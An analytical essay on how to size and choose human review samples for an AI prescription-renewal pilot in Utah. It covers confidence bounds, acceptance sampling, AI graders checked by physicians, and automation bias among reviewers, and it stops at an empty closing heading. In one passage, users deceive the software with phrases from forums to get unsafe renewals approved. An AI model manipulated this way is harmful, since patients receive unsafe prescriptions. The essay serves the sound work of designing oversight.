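A clean batch bounds the average error rate across all the drugs in it, but the rate for a single drug could be far higher. Under the signed agreement, 250 patients spread over 192 listed drugs come to about 1.3 per drug. Even if each drug were equally likely to come up, about 52 would have no cases on average. Real requests will concentrate on popular drugs, so even more drugs will have none.

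The table shows how the upper bound falls as the number of clean cases grows. The figures are exact calculations rather than rule-of-three estimates, because the rule gives a bound that is too high in very small samples.

| Clean cases | Upper confidence bound | Where Utah's rules would produce about this many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | An average drug, under the signed agreement |
| 5 | 45% | An average drug for inflammation and pain, under the amended rule |
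| 50 | 5.8% | An average blood thinner, under the amended rule |
| 250 | 1.2% | One medication group, under the amended rule |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | The first two phases of the signed agreement |
| 2,250 | 0.13% | Nine medication groups combined, under the amended rule |

The medication groups in the rows for the amended rule are assumed to be the nine classes in the signed drug list. The 0.13% bound in the last row is for all nine groups together, weighted equally. It does not apply to blood thinners alone, for which the bound, based on 250 cases, is 1.2%.

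More groups also mean more chances for one of them to pass by luck. If the true error rate in every group were 1.2%, each group would have a 5% chance of showing no errors in its sample. The chance that at least one of the nine would show none is 1 − 0.95^9, or 37%. An official who saw errors in eight groups and none in the ninth might conclude that the ninth was safer, even though its true error rate was the same.

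These bounds assume that results for one drug are no evidence about another, which is too pessimistic. The software reads every label the same way and queries the same prescription database for every drug, so reading 250 labels correctly is decent evidence that it can handle the label of a drug that was not among them. Other steps are specific to the drug. How well the software handles statins has little to do with whether it correctly flags that a patient on one medicine needs a kidney test, or that another medicine is dangerous in pregnancy. The batch therefore supports claims about the shared steps fairly well but hardly supports claims about the clinical rules for particular drugs.

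An overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in a small group of patients. Suppose 5% of users have kidney disease, and the software makes a wrong approval for one in ten of them but for nobody else. The overall error rate is 0.5%, and a batch of 250 cases has a 29% chance of showing no errors. Utah's office has said it plans to collect data on effects across specific patient populations, but it put safety measures first.

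FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI, the company preparing a second Utah pilot for long-term prescriptions, has a first list of about 148 drugs and will start with the lower-risk ones. A batch of 250 cases would still average only 1.7 per drug, but starting with lower-risk drugs partly addresses this problem. If the software is wrong about an unfamiliar drug, the patient is less likely to be harmed, and the steps shared across drugs are tested before the riskier ones are added.

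### What the bound takes for granted

The bound of 1.2% depends on four assumptions, and none of them is safe in Utah.

The cases have to be independent. If they are drawn at random, they can be independent even when the software makes the same mistake every time the same situation comes up. If the software always misreads one pharmacy's labels, for example, the error rate from that fault is just that pharmacy's share of cases. Cases are no longer independent when a mistake about one patient carries over into several of them. Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use of Doctronic was "off the charts", with many patients returning almost immediately for a second or third prescription.

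A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per patient and ρ, which normally runs from 0 to 1, measures how strongly errors for the same patient are correlated. With three prescriptions per patient and ρ at 0.5, 250 prescriptions provide as much information as 125 independent ones, and the bound for a batch with no errors found doubles to 2.4%. If ρ is 1, meaning a patient's renewals are either all right or all wrong, the bound is 3.5%. This problem was smaller under the signed agreement, which counted patients, than it is under the amended one, which counts prescriptions. Doctronic could remove most of the problem by reporting how many different patients each group of 250 contains.

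Early users also have to resemble later ones for the batch to predict the later error rate. If a different kind of patient joins, the overall rate becomes a weighted average of the rates for the original patients and the newcomers. Suppose the original rate is at its bound of 1.2%, and a fifth of later users are frail patients on many medicines, for whom the software errs 5% of the time. The overall rate is then 0.8 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 5%, or just under 2%. The newcomers could also be easier cases and lower the rate. We can't tell from the batch which will happen, and reviewing another thousand patients of the original kind would not help. New drugs raise the same problem. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs such as GLP-1s, which treat diabetes and obesity, once the system has proved safe. The batch will contain no cases involving these drugs, so any evidence about them will have to come from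 the shared steps.

The third assumption is that the software stays the same. Doctronic's part of the contract provides for using clinical outcomes to further train the AI. Utah has also made changes during the pilot. Its slides for the licensing board mention a clarified process for certain drugs and improved health record requirements. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of "scope creep", in which vendors substantially alter a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than it first received. Utah's slides list checks for model drift, a gradual change in a model's performance, among the state's ideas for long-term regulation.

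An update that only makes the software refuse more requests adds no wrong approvals, but Doctronic wants to use the findings on over-caution to make the software approve more. Of the 70 escalations in a typical batch of 250, physicians would consider about 22 needless and 48 justified. Software tuned to approve requests like the 22 might also start to approve some that look like the 48, and the batch contains no approvals of either kind. The old bound would then no longer cover all the software's approvals.

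Doctronic could recover some of the lost evidence by running the new version on the stored cases. If it made the same decision in all 250, the physicians' verdicts would still apply and the bound would still be 1.2%. This would not work if the engineers had used those cases to tune the update, or if the new version asked different questions whose answers are not in the files.

Finally, the calculation assumes that users aren't trying to deceive the software. A random patient may have a one-in-a-million chance of happening to use the phrase that gets an unsafe renewal approved, while someone who has read the phrase on an internet forum succeeds every time. The bound does not apply to attackers like this because they choose their cases. They raise the overall rate of wrong approvals by their share of users multiplied by their success rate. If one user in 200 tries to deceive the software and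 60% of them succeed, they add 0.3 percentage points, or 300 wrong approvals in 100,000.

The first 250 cases are an especially poor guide to this risk, because patients who know a physician will read their file have less reason to lie to the software than they will once physicians stop reviewing cases.

Of these failures, only clustering has a simple numerical correction, and it requires a guess at ρ. The honest way to handle the rest is to report 1.2% as the bound only for this version of the software, used in good faith by patients like those in the batch.

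### A first screen, with more stages behind it

Defenders of a small batch can accept nearly all of this and still think 250 is enough. In their view, the first batch only has to show that the software is safe enough for the next 1,000 patients, whose renewals physicians will also check, not that it is safe for 100,000 renewals. Mark Steinagel and Zach Boyd relied on this staged approach to defend the pilot in their reply to the licensing board.

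Reviewing the first 250 cases can reveal gross faults. Software that wrongly approved one renewal in 20 would produce about 12 wrong approvals in those cases, where a physician could stop each one before it reached the pharmacy, and about 50 in the next 1,000. If the first 250 are clean, the next 1,000 would contain only 12 wrong approvals even at the upper bound of the error rate, and many of those would do no harm. A larger first batch would reduce that number further, but it would take more of physicians' time and keep patients waiting for a review that most of them do not need. It seems reasonable to accept this risk for statins and allergy tablets, where a physician who reads the file a few days later can usually correct a mistake with a phone call.

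The defence of the small batch is weaker where harm is quick and irreversible, as it can be with blood thinners, because a retrospective review may come too late. The later stages still add evidence about such drugs, but they no longer provide the protection that was supposed to justify the batch's size.

The defence also depends on physicians reviewing every decision in Phase Two. The signed agreement requires this, but according to Fierce Healthcare the company will sample only 10% of cases. If that is right, physicians would read about 100 of the next 1,000 cases, and with 350 clean cases in all, the upper bound would be about 0.9% instead of 0.24%. Even the 0.24% bound holds only if the software stays the same and the patients are similar throughout.

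In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen objects that human review under such designs becomes "episodic rather than continuous". A random sample taken every month keeps adding evidence for as long as the system runs, so episodic review is not a statistical defect in itself, but the evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose the software issues 1,000 renewals a month, physicians check 10% of them, and one renewal in 1,000 is wrong. In a given month, the sample has less than a 10% chance of containing a wrong approval. Over a year, the chance rises to 70%, but by then the software will have issued about 12 wrong approvals and physicians will have read about one of them. If physicians check only 5% of renewals, the chance of finding any wrong approval in the year is 45%.

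The extra stages do little to catch a fault that affects one renewal in 10,000. There is an 88% chance that the fault appears in none of the 1,250 cases in the first two phases. A year of monthly 10% samples at the same volume would have about an 11% chance of finding it.

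## Choosing how many cases to review, and which

Utah and Doctronic set the number of cases at 250 in their contract without deriving it from an error rate. Factory inspectors usually first decide what share of defects would be intolerable, then calculate how many items to check. The result is an acceptance plan, a rule fixed in advance under which inspectors review n cases and pass the system if they find at most c errors.

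The method comes from the American telephone industry. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) used probability theory to keep defective batches from buyers at the lowest inspection cost. Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) provided ready-made plans for Bell telephone equipment and dated the underlying idea to 1924. The practice spread during the Second World War because the American military needed to assure the quality of its supplies. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) traces the later military standard to wartime sampling plans.

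### From a tolerable error rate to a plan

A regulator designing a plan for prescription renewals would have to make four choices before calculating anything.

1. Define the error. The plan counts each case as either good or bad, so the regulator must settle beforehand whether a physician who only wants one more blood test has found an error. One workable definition is an approval that two physicians, reading separately, would both have stopped.
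2. Set the error rate that the review must not miss, say 2%.
3. Set the tolerated chance of passing a system that bad. Dodge and Romig called this the consumer's risk and used 10%, the value they had found most useful in practice.
4. Choose a rate that is good enough, say 0.5%, and the tolerated chance of failing a system that good, say 5%. This is the producer's risk.

The chance that a system with error rate p passes is the chance of finding c or fewer errors in n cases. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, gives this chance as the sum, for d from 0 to c, of C(n, d) × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d), where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d cases from n. In this example, the sum must be at most 10% when p is 2% and at least 95% when p is 0.5%. No formula gives n and c directly, but trial and error works. For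 each c, the table shows the smallest n that gives the 2% system at most a 10% chance of passing, and the 0.5% system's chance of passing with that n.

| Errors allowed (c) | Cases needed (n) | Chance that the 0.5% system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114 | 56% |
| 1 | 194 | 75% |
| 2 | 265 | 85% |
| 3 | 333 | 91% |
| 4 | 398 | 94.9% |
| 5 | 462 | 97% |

Strictly, only the last plan meets both requirements. The plan with 398 cases misses by a tenth of a percentage point, and few people would review 64 more cases to close that gap. All six plans protect patients from the 2% system equally well. The extra cases mainly reduce the company's risk of failing through bad luck, so a company that asks for a smaller batch is mainly accepting more of that risk.

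### Plans with 250 cases

A regulator who wants to keep the number 250 can still choose c. The table gives the chance of passing at three settings.

| True error rate | No errors allowed | Two allowed | Four allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 29% | 87% | 99% |
| 1% | 8% | 54% | 89% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 12% | 44% |
| 3% | Under 0.1% | 2% | 13% |

Allowing up to two errors is a sensible compromise if the aim is to distinguish a system with a 0.5% error rate from one with a 3% rate. A system with a 1% error rate would have a roughly even chance of passing. Allowing no errors would protect patients better, but it would also fail the 0.5% system about seven times in ten.

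Legion Health's pass mark, above 98% agreement over 250 requests, allows at most four disagreements. Software with which physicians disagree on 2% of requests would pass 44% of the time. Whether that is lenient depends on what Legion counts as a disagreement. At Doctronic's early agreement rate of 91%, the chance of passing would be negligible. If only the roughly 3% of approvals that neither physician endorsed counted as disagreements, the same software, judged on the same cases, would pass 13% of the time.

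By coincidence, Dodge and Romig printed the same plan in 1941, with 250 items and four allowed defects. They were inspecting lots of 1,000 and wanted at most a 10% chance of accepting a lot with 3% defective. But they did not recommend it. When a lot failed, the inspectors had to check all the remaining items, so the cheapest plan was the one that minimised sampling and re-checking together. For a factory that normally produced 0.45% defective items, the results were:

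| Sample | Defects allowed | Good lots that fail | Average items inspected per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% | 255 |

The smallest sample was the most expensive because it sent so many good lots back for full inspection. Similarly, if failing the first batch means that physicians go on reading every case, an AI pilot that allows no errors in a short batch may use more physician time than one that allows some errors in a longer batch.

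Their figures do not apply exactly to the software, though. A sample of 250 is a quarter of a lot of 1,000, so its error rate varies less by chance than that of 250 cases from an open-ended stream of renewals. The chance of passing at a 3% error rate is therefore 10% in their table and 13% for the software.

### Rare errors need thousands of cases

If the software makes errors that could kill, a regulator may want the review to include at least one example. When such an error occurs in a fraction p of cases, a 95% chance of seeing one requires ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) reviews, or roughly 3/p, which is the rule of three solved for sample size. An error that occurs once in 100 cases requires about 300 reviews, once in 1,000 about 3,000, and once in 10,000 about 30,000. At three minutes a file, 30,000 reviews would take a physician 1,500 hours.

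Careless reviewing raises these numbers further. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which covers checking records of AI agents at work, puts the number of reviews needed to rule out a 5% error rate at more than 119 if reviewers miss half the errors. Reviewers who caught every error would need 59. If reviewers miss half the errors, ruling out a once-in-1,000 error in renewals would take about 6,000 reviews.

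Nobody is likely to fund such a batch for each of nine medication groups. A regulator worried about a rare, serious error would gain more by choosing the cases well than by adding a few hundred more.

### Four ways to choose the cases

Utah's pilots review consecutive cases. This protects every patient in the batch and prevents staff from choosing which files to pull. But the batch contains whoever arrives first, and a company can influence who that is by choosing where to advertise.

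A random sample gives every case in a period the same chance of review. The pass probabilities above assume this kind of sample, as Dodge and Romig did. Random selection suits retrospective review better than pre-issuance review, because prescriptions outside the sample go to the pharmacy without being reviewed first. It also tends to reproduce the mix of patients, which is a drawback if dangerous cases are rare, because the sample will probably contain few of them.

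Suppose 5% of renewal requests are high-risk, meaning they involve a blood thinner or a patient with failing kidneys. A random sample of 250 would contain about 12 of them, though it could easily contain anywhere from 6 to 19. If reviewers found no errors in 12 high-risk cases, the upper confidence bound on the error rate for high-risk patients would still be 22%. In a stratified sample, the designers divide the cases into groups beforehand and set a quota for each. If they chose 125 high-risk cases and 125 ordinary ones, and reviewers found no errors, the high-risk bound would fall to 2.4%.

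A stratified batch no longer resembles the population, so its raw error rate is misleading. Say that physicians find five wrong approvals among the 125 high-risk cases (4%) and one among the 125 ordinary cases (0.8%). The raw rate is 6 in 250, or 2.4%. To recover the overall rate, multiply each group's rate by its share of all requests and add the results:

0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.8% = 0.2% + 0.76% = 0.96%

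The overall estimate depends heavily on the one error found among ordinary patients. It would have been 0.2% with no such errors and 1.7% with two. If physicians found no errors in either group, the upper bound on the overall rate would be about 2.2%, compared with 1.2% for a random sample of the same size with no errors. Splitting the sample evenly therefore makes the estimate for high-risk patients more precise but the overall estimate less precise.

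Survey statisticians calculate the best split with the classical Neyman allocation, which makes each group's quota proportional to its share of the population multiplied by the standard deviation of outcomes within it (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026, *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*). With error rates of 4% and 0.8%, the high-risk group would get only about 26 of the 250 reviews. But this split is best for estimating how often the software errs, which counts every error equally. If a wrong approval does ten times as much harm in the high-risk group, and the aim is to estimate total harm, the formula assigns that group about 134 reviews, so the even split is close to ideal.

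Filling a quota of 125 high-risk cases takes about 2,500 requests, because only one in 20 qualifies, but it need not take more physician time. Physicians could read every request at first, stop reading ordinary renewals after 125, and keep reading high-risk ones until they had read 125 of those too. They would still read 250 files in total. The company would lose its single launch date, but I see little else against this approach for a drug list as mixed as Utah's.

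Risk-weighted selection sets a separate chance of review for each case. A patient on three interacting drugs might have a 50% chance, and a healthy patient on a statin a 2% chance. To estimate the overall error rate, reviewers count each error as one divided by the case's chance of review, so an error counts as two if the chance was 50% and as 50 if it was 2%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes this weighting as the usual correction when people label cases chosen according to a model's uncertainty. The weighting works only if every case has some chance of review and someone records that chance.

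*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for when to review a case. A review pays for itself if the chance of an error exceeds r + c/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review, c here is the cost of the review, and L is the loss from an error. Suppose a review costs $10 and r is 0.1%. For a statin, where an error might cost $200 to put right, review pays for itself only if the chance of an error is above 5.1%. For a blood thinner, where an error might cause a bleed that costs $50,000, the threshold is 0.12%. The dollar figures are invented, but the two drugs would need different thresholds under any plausible figures.

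Some of the reviews should go to cases that nothing has flagged, not only to those the AI flags as doubtful. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the use of AI flags to choose cases for review in American food assistance. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it was able to detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, and adding ordinary review of other cases raised that to 25. Even perfect flagging would have missed the kinds of error that the AI could not detect. Doctronic's software already escalates low-confidence cases, so the wrong approvals that matter most are those made with high confidence.

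Deployers can also use reviewers' verdicts to limit what the system decides alone. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses expert reviews from a pilot to choose among release rules, such as different confidence thresholds, with a guaranteed limit on the chance of choosing one whose error rate is too high. The experts must judge the answers that each rule would release. *READY or Not* (2026) tests systems on 375 held-out cases, with a pass mark for human and machine together. However, a system that sends every case to a person can pass if the assumed quality of human review is high enough, so regulators would also need to look at the escalation rate.

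### Spot-checks after the batch

After the batch, the share of cases that physicians read determines how long a fault can go unseen. If physicians review 5% of 1,000 monthly renewals, they read 50 files a month. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 cases appears about once a month, and each occurrence has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so physicians see it once every 20 months on average.

Higher volume shortens the wait but does not reduce the number of patients affected. At 10,000 renewals a month, the average wait falls to two months, but the fault occurs ten times a month. At either volume, the fault will have occurred 20 times on average by the time a physician first reads an example. This number is one divided by the share of renewals reviewed, so reviewing 10% would reduce it to ten.

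Stratifying the spot-checks helps if the danger is concentrated in a small group of patients. If 5% of patients are at high risk, 1,000 monthly renewals include 50 high-risk ones, and a random 5% sample includes two or three of those. If physicians instead read 25 high-risk files and 25 ordinary ones, they find a fault that occurs once in 1,000 renewals, and only in high-risk patients, after two months on average rather than 20. An equally rare fault that affects only ordinary patients would take 38 months to find, which is tolerable if it only wastes a few antihistamines.

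Spot-checks are also slow to reveal sudden deterioration. If an update raised the rate of wrong approvals from 0.5% to 3%, the next 50 reviews would have a 78% chance of including at least one wrong approval. That chance would be 22% even without the update, so a single error is weak evidence of deterioration. Waiting for two errors in a month would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 3%, but it would also reduce the chance of catching the deterioration in its first month to 44%.

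Dodge proposed a plan in 1943 that combines full review with spot-checks. Inspectors check every item until they have seen i good ones in a row, then check only a fraction f, and return to checking everything as soon as they find a defect (Hryniewicz, 2011, *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*). Utah's signed agreement has a similar sequence, but it doesn't require the 250 patients' cases to be free of errors, and nothing automatically returns the pilot to full review.

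With i = 250 and f = 5%, a system that errs 0.5% of the time would need about 500 cases on average to finish the first stage, compared with about 1,130 for one that errs 1% of the time and about 7,800 for one that errs 2% of the time. The plan therefore requires more review when the software makes more errors, and nobody has to know the error rate beforehand. As long as that rate is constant and physicians correct every error they read, the average rate of errors reaching patients never exceeds about 0.6%, however bad the software is.

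The guarantee weakens if the error rate can change. Hryniewicz gives the limit for the worst pattern, in which errors appear just when inspectors reduce their checks. With these settings, that limit is 7%. He considers the pattern hardly realistic, but an AI system updated soon after the full review ends could come closer to it than a factory machine would. The rule also causes frequent switching, since a single error restarts the full review. A later version by Dodge and Torrey restarts it only if a second error follows within a set number of reviewed cases.

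*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method with the same goal for AI decisions, which uses the system's confidence scores to choose which ones to audit. The method keeps the long-run rate of uncorrected errors near a chosen limit with as few audits as possible, and does not require a constant error rate. Like Dodge's plan, it assumes that the auditor corrects every error in the audited cases.

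### AI graders checked by people

A second AI system could grade all 30,000 renewals for a fraction of the cost of physicians. The trouble, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, is that an estimate from AI grades alone is biased, while one from a small set of human grades is imprecise. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. The AI grades every case, people grade a random few, and the comparison on those few corrects the AI's overall figure. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, give the estimate as:

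human error rate in the sample + AI error rate over all cases − AI error rate in the sample

Suppose the AI grader marks 3% of 10,000 renewals as wrong. Among the 250 that physicians also read, it marks 4% as wrong and the physicians mark 2%. The estimated error rate is 2% + 3% − 4%, or 1%. The method lowers the physicians' figure because the sample evidently contained a larger share of suspicious cases than the full set. On average, the estimate is right even if the grader is poor, because any consistent bias appears in both of the grader's figures and cancels out.

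A poor grader makes the estimate noisier, and when errors are rare, even a fairly good one can. Suppose 1% of approvals are wrong, and the AI grader catches 80% of those but also flags 2% of the sound ones, so most of its flags are false alarms. The basic method, applied to 250 physician reviews and a very large pool of AI grades, would then be about as precise as 115 physician reviews alone.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the AI correction by a weight that it learns from the human-graded cases, so a poor grader has less influence. In very large samples, it never does worse than human grades alone. With the grader above, it should make 250 reviews as precise as about 320 reviews by physicians alone. But it has to learn the weight from the two or three wrong approvals that a batch of 250 would contain. Mani and colleagues worked out exactly how much this adds to the variance for a version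 that learns the weight on one half of the sample and applies it to the other. Under their formula, the variance in this example is about 6% higher than with physicians alone. The method matches physicians alone at a little over 300 reviews, and 2,500 reviews would be as precise as about 3,100 by physicians alone.

Wrong approvals are too rare for the simple rule of thumb to apply, because the rule assumes data that follow a bell curve. Under that rule, a correlation of about 0.09 between AI and human grades is enough to help with 250 cases, so the correlation of 0.47 here would have wrongly suggested a benefit.

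AI grading works much better for common outcomes. If 31% of escalations are needless, as in Doctronic's early data, a grader that caught 80% of those and wrongly marked 10% of the others would make an estimate from 70 reviewed escalations about as precise as one from 125 reviewed without it. AI grading could therefore help Doctronic measure over-caution sooner than it could help the state measure danger.

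Confidence intervals can also be too narrow when few cases have human labels. Mani and colleagues tested the version of PPI++ that uses the same cases to learn the weight and make the estimate. With 20 human labels on data from AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, its intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Intervals based on human labels alone were wider and missed less often.

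Liu and colleagues tested whether a simpler use of AI grades would work as well. They used three datasets of human preferences between AI answers, and 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against cited evidence. Their preferred method is to sort the cases into ten bins by AI score, have people grade the same share of each bin, and take the weighted average of the human grades. Without the bins, the squared error on the preference data was 7% to 62% higher for the same number of human grades. With the bins, adding even the best possible linear prediction-powered correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

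They also tried giving more human labels to the bins where the AI scores implied more uncertainty. The effect ranged from a 50% reduction in squared error to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the scores implied near certainty that the answers in the top bin were supported, so the rule cut that bin from 25 human labels to five. People found that only 77% of those answers were supported. A team could make the same mistake with prescriptions if it skipped human review of the approvals its AI grader scored as most certain.

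Adding more AI graders may help little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites evidence that a large panel can amount to only a few independent votes. The choice of cases for human grading matters more. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods, which combine human and AI grades, assume that earlier results do not influence which cases are sampled. Physicians who let one suspicious file lead them to the next would therefore invalidate the estimate. An audit confined to one kind of AI verdict also misses errors in the others. The physician's audit in Doctronic's urgent-care study covered only cases the AI had graded as mismatches, so it could not find false matches.

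Prediction-powered inference also assumes the human grades are correct. If physicians overlook half of the wrong approvals they read, its estimate will approach half the true error rate, and adding AI grades will only make that wrong estimate look more precise.

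## How well human reviewers catch errors

Two rates describe how accurately a physician reviews renewals: her sensitivity, which is the share of wrong approvals she stops, and her false-objection rate, which is the share of sound approvals she objects to. Low sensitivity makes the software look safer than it is, while false objections make it look worse. The usual calculation for a clean batch assumes that she stops every wrong approval, but physicians in experiments have fallen well short of that.

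### Experiments with wrong advice

The experiment closest to pre-issuance review in Utah used messages instead of prescriptions, but the job was much the same, since physicians had to correct plausible drafts before they went out. Biro and colleagues (2025), whose study is summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians corrected them before "sending" the replies. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one of the 20 dealt with all four, although 90% of the group called the drafts trustworthy. This was a small simulation, and the physicians did not also write replies from scratch, so we can't tell how many mistakes they would have made on their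 own.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a randomised trial of automation bias, people's tendency to accept machine output they should reject. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got error-free recommendations, while the rest got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given error-free recommendations ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given recommendations with errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points.

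That gap is an average over six cases, only three of which included wrong advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered accuracy on the affected cases by about 37 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, whereas a physician who reviews renewals cannot avoid seeing the software's decision. Because the trial compared flawed advice with sound advice, part of the gap may reflect help that the group given flawed advice did not get. The trial does not show how either group would have done with no advice.

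In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these (65%).

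Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support it. The sources may not account for the whole difference, because a physician who was already half persuaded may have been quicker to see support in them. Still, a renewal file that cites a guideline for every step could make a bad approval harder to spot.

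*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a lower rate in pathology. Experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then judged again with AI advice. They changed a right judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The 560 include cases in which the advice was right, so 7% understates how often the experts gave in to bad advice. The advice led them to correct only 29 wrong judgements.

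Much of the earlier evidence comes from studies of radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions affected very experienced readers less than inexperienced ones, but still lowered the share of mammograms they rated correctly from 82% to 46%. Among inexperienced readers, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

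Some of this deference may have little to do with AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people also defer more when an output is harder to verify. For example, a reviewer can compare the name on a pill bottle with the name on an account in seconds, but she may be unable to tell whether a patient's kidneys still tolerate a dose if the file has no recent test.

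The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two ways automated systems mislead people. Users overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. A wrong approval can lead a reviewer to make both mistakes, because the file contains no warning and recommends renewal.

Advice that corrects 110 answers and makes 23 correct ones wrong helps patients overall, but it distorts measurement of the AI. Whenever a reviewer drops an objection because of the software's advice, the case is recorded as an agreement, regardless of whether the reviewer or the software was right.

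### Why rare errors are easier to miss

In these experiments, the researchers made errors common so that they could study them. Half of the cases in the second group of Qazi's trial came with wrong advice, as did 12 of Dratsch's last 40 mammograms. A first batch of renewals might contain one wrong approval in 100, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear.

Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this prevalence effect in 2005. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, volunteers searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. One explanation, set out in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. They also seem to want stronger evidence before they report a target.

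The best test with professionals is *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), which added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists in a working hospital. The cases were spread over nine months, so cancers made up only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

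The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient was waiting. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful, yet they missed fewer cancers in the laboratory. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites similar effects among airport baggage screeners and laboratory staff who check for cervical cancer. But in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, neither experts nor novices missed more lesions when lesions were rare, possibly because the task was easy.

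All of these people were searching images. A reviewer of renewal files may use a fixed list of questions, which could keep her from stopping too soon. But she can also come to expect that everything is in order, and nothing in the image studies suggests that professional training removes that expectation.

If the effect does carry over, improvements in the software will look larger than they are. Suppose engineers reduce wrong approvals from 10% to 1%, and reviewers miss errors at the rates that Wolfe measured. The reviewers would record errors in 8.4% of approvals before the improvement and 0.7% after it, a 12-fold drop when the true drop was 10-fold. They would also be least likely to catch an error just when a clean batch was about to end the review.

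### Correcting the bound for missed errors

Suppose a share p of approvals are wrong and a physician catches a share s of those errors. Each case then has a probability ps of producing a recorded error. If 250 cases have no recorded errors, the upper confidence bound on ps is 1.19%, so the bound on p is 1.19% divided by s. With the 70% sensitivity that radiologists showed in the clinic, the bound on p is 1.7%, compared with 1.2% for a perfect reviewer.

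| Share of wrong approvals caught | Upper confidence bound after 250 clean cases | Clean cases needed for a bound of 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2% | 250 |
| 90% | 1.3% | 278 |
| 70% | 1.7% | 357 |
| Half | 2.4% | 500 |
| A third | 3.6% | 750 |

The last row corresponds to the physicians who checked message drafts. If renewal reviewers were no better at catching errors, a batch in which they found none could still mean 3,600 wrong approvals in 100,000, three times the figure before correcting for missed errors.

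Nobody knows the reviewers' sensitivity, s, for renewals, and measuring it takes more cases than one might expect. Suppose a company planted 20 wrong approvals among the real ones and its physicians caught 14. The observed sensitivity would be 70%, but the true value could plausibly be as low as 49%, which would raise the bound to 2.4%. If they caught 70 of 100, the true value could be as low as about 62%, giving a bound of 1.9%. These figures are deliberately cautious because they combine pessimistic values for both the reviewers and the software.

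Some errors, such as renewing a blood thinner when the software's questions missed an ulcer, leave no trace in the file. If 80% of wrong approvals are visible in the file and physicians catch 70% of those, overall sensitivity is 56% and the bound is 2.1%. Planting doctored files would measure only the 70% catch rate. To measure the rest, the company would have to send test patients through the whole process, each with a concealed problem that good questioning should reveal.

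### Disagreement between competent reviewers

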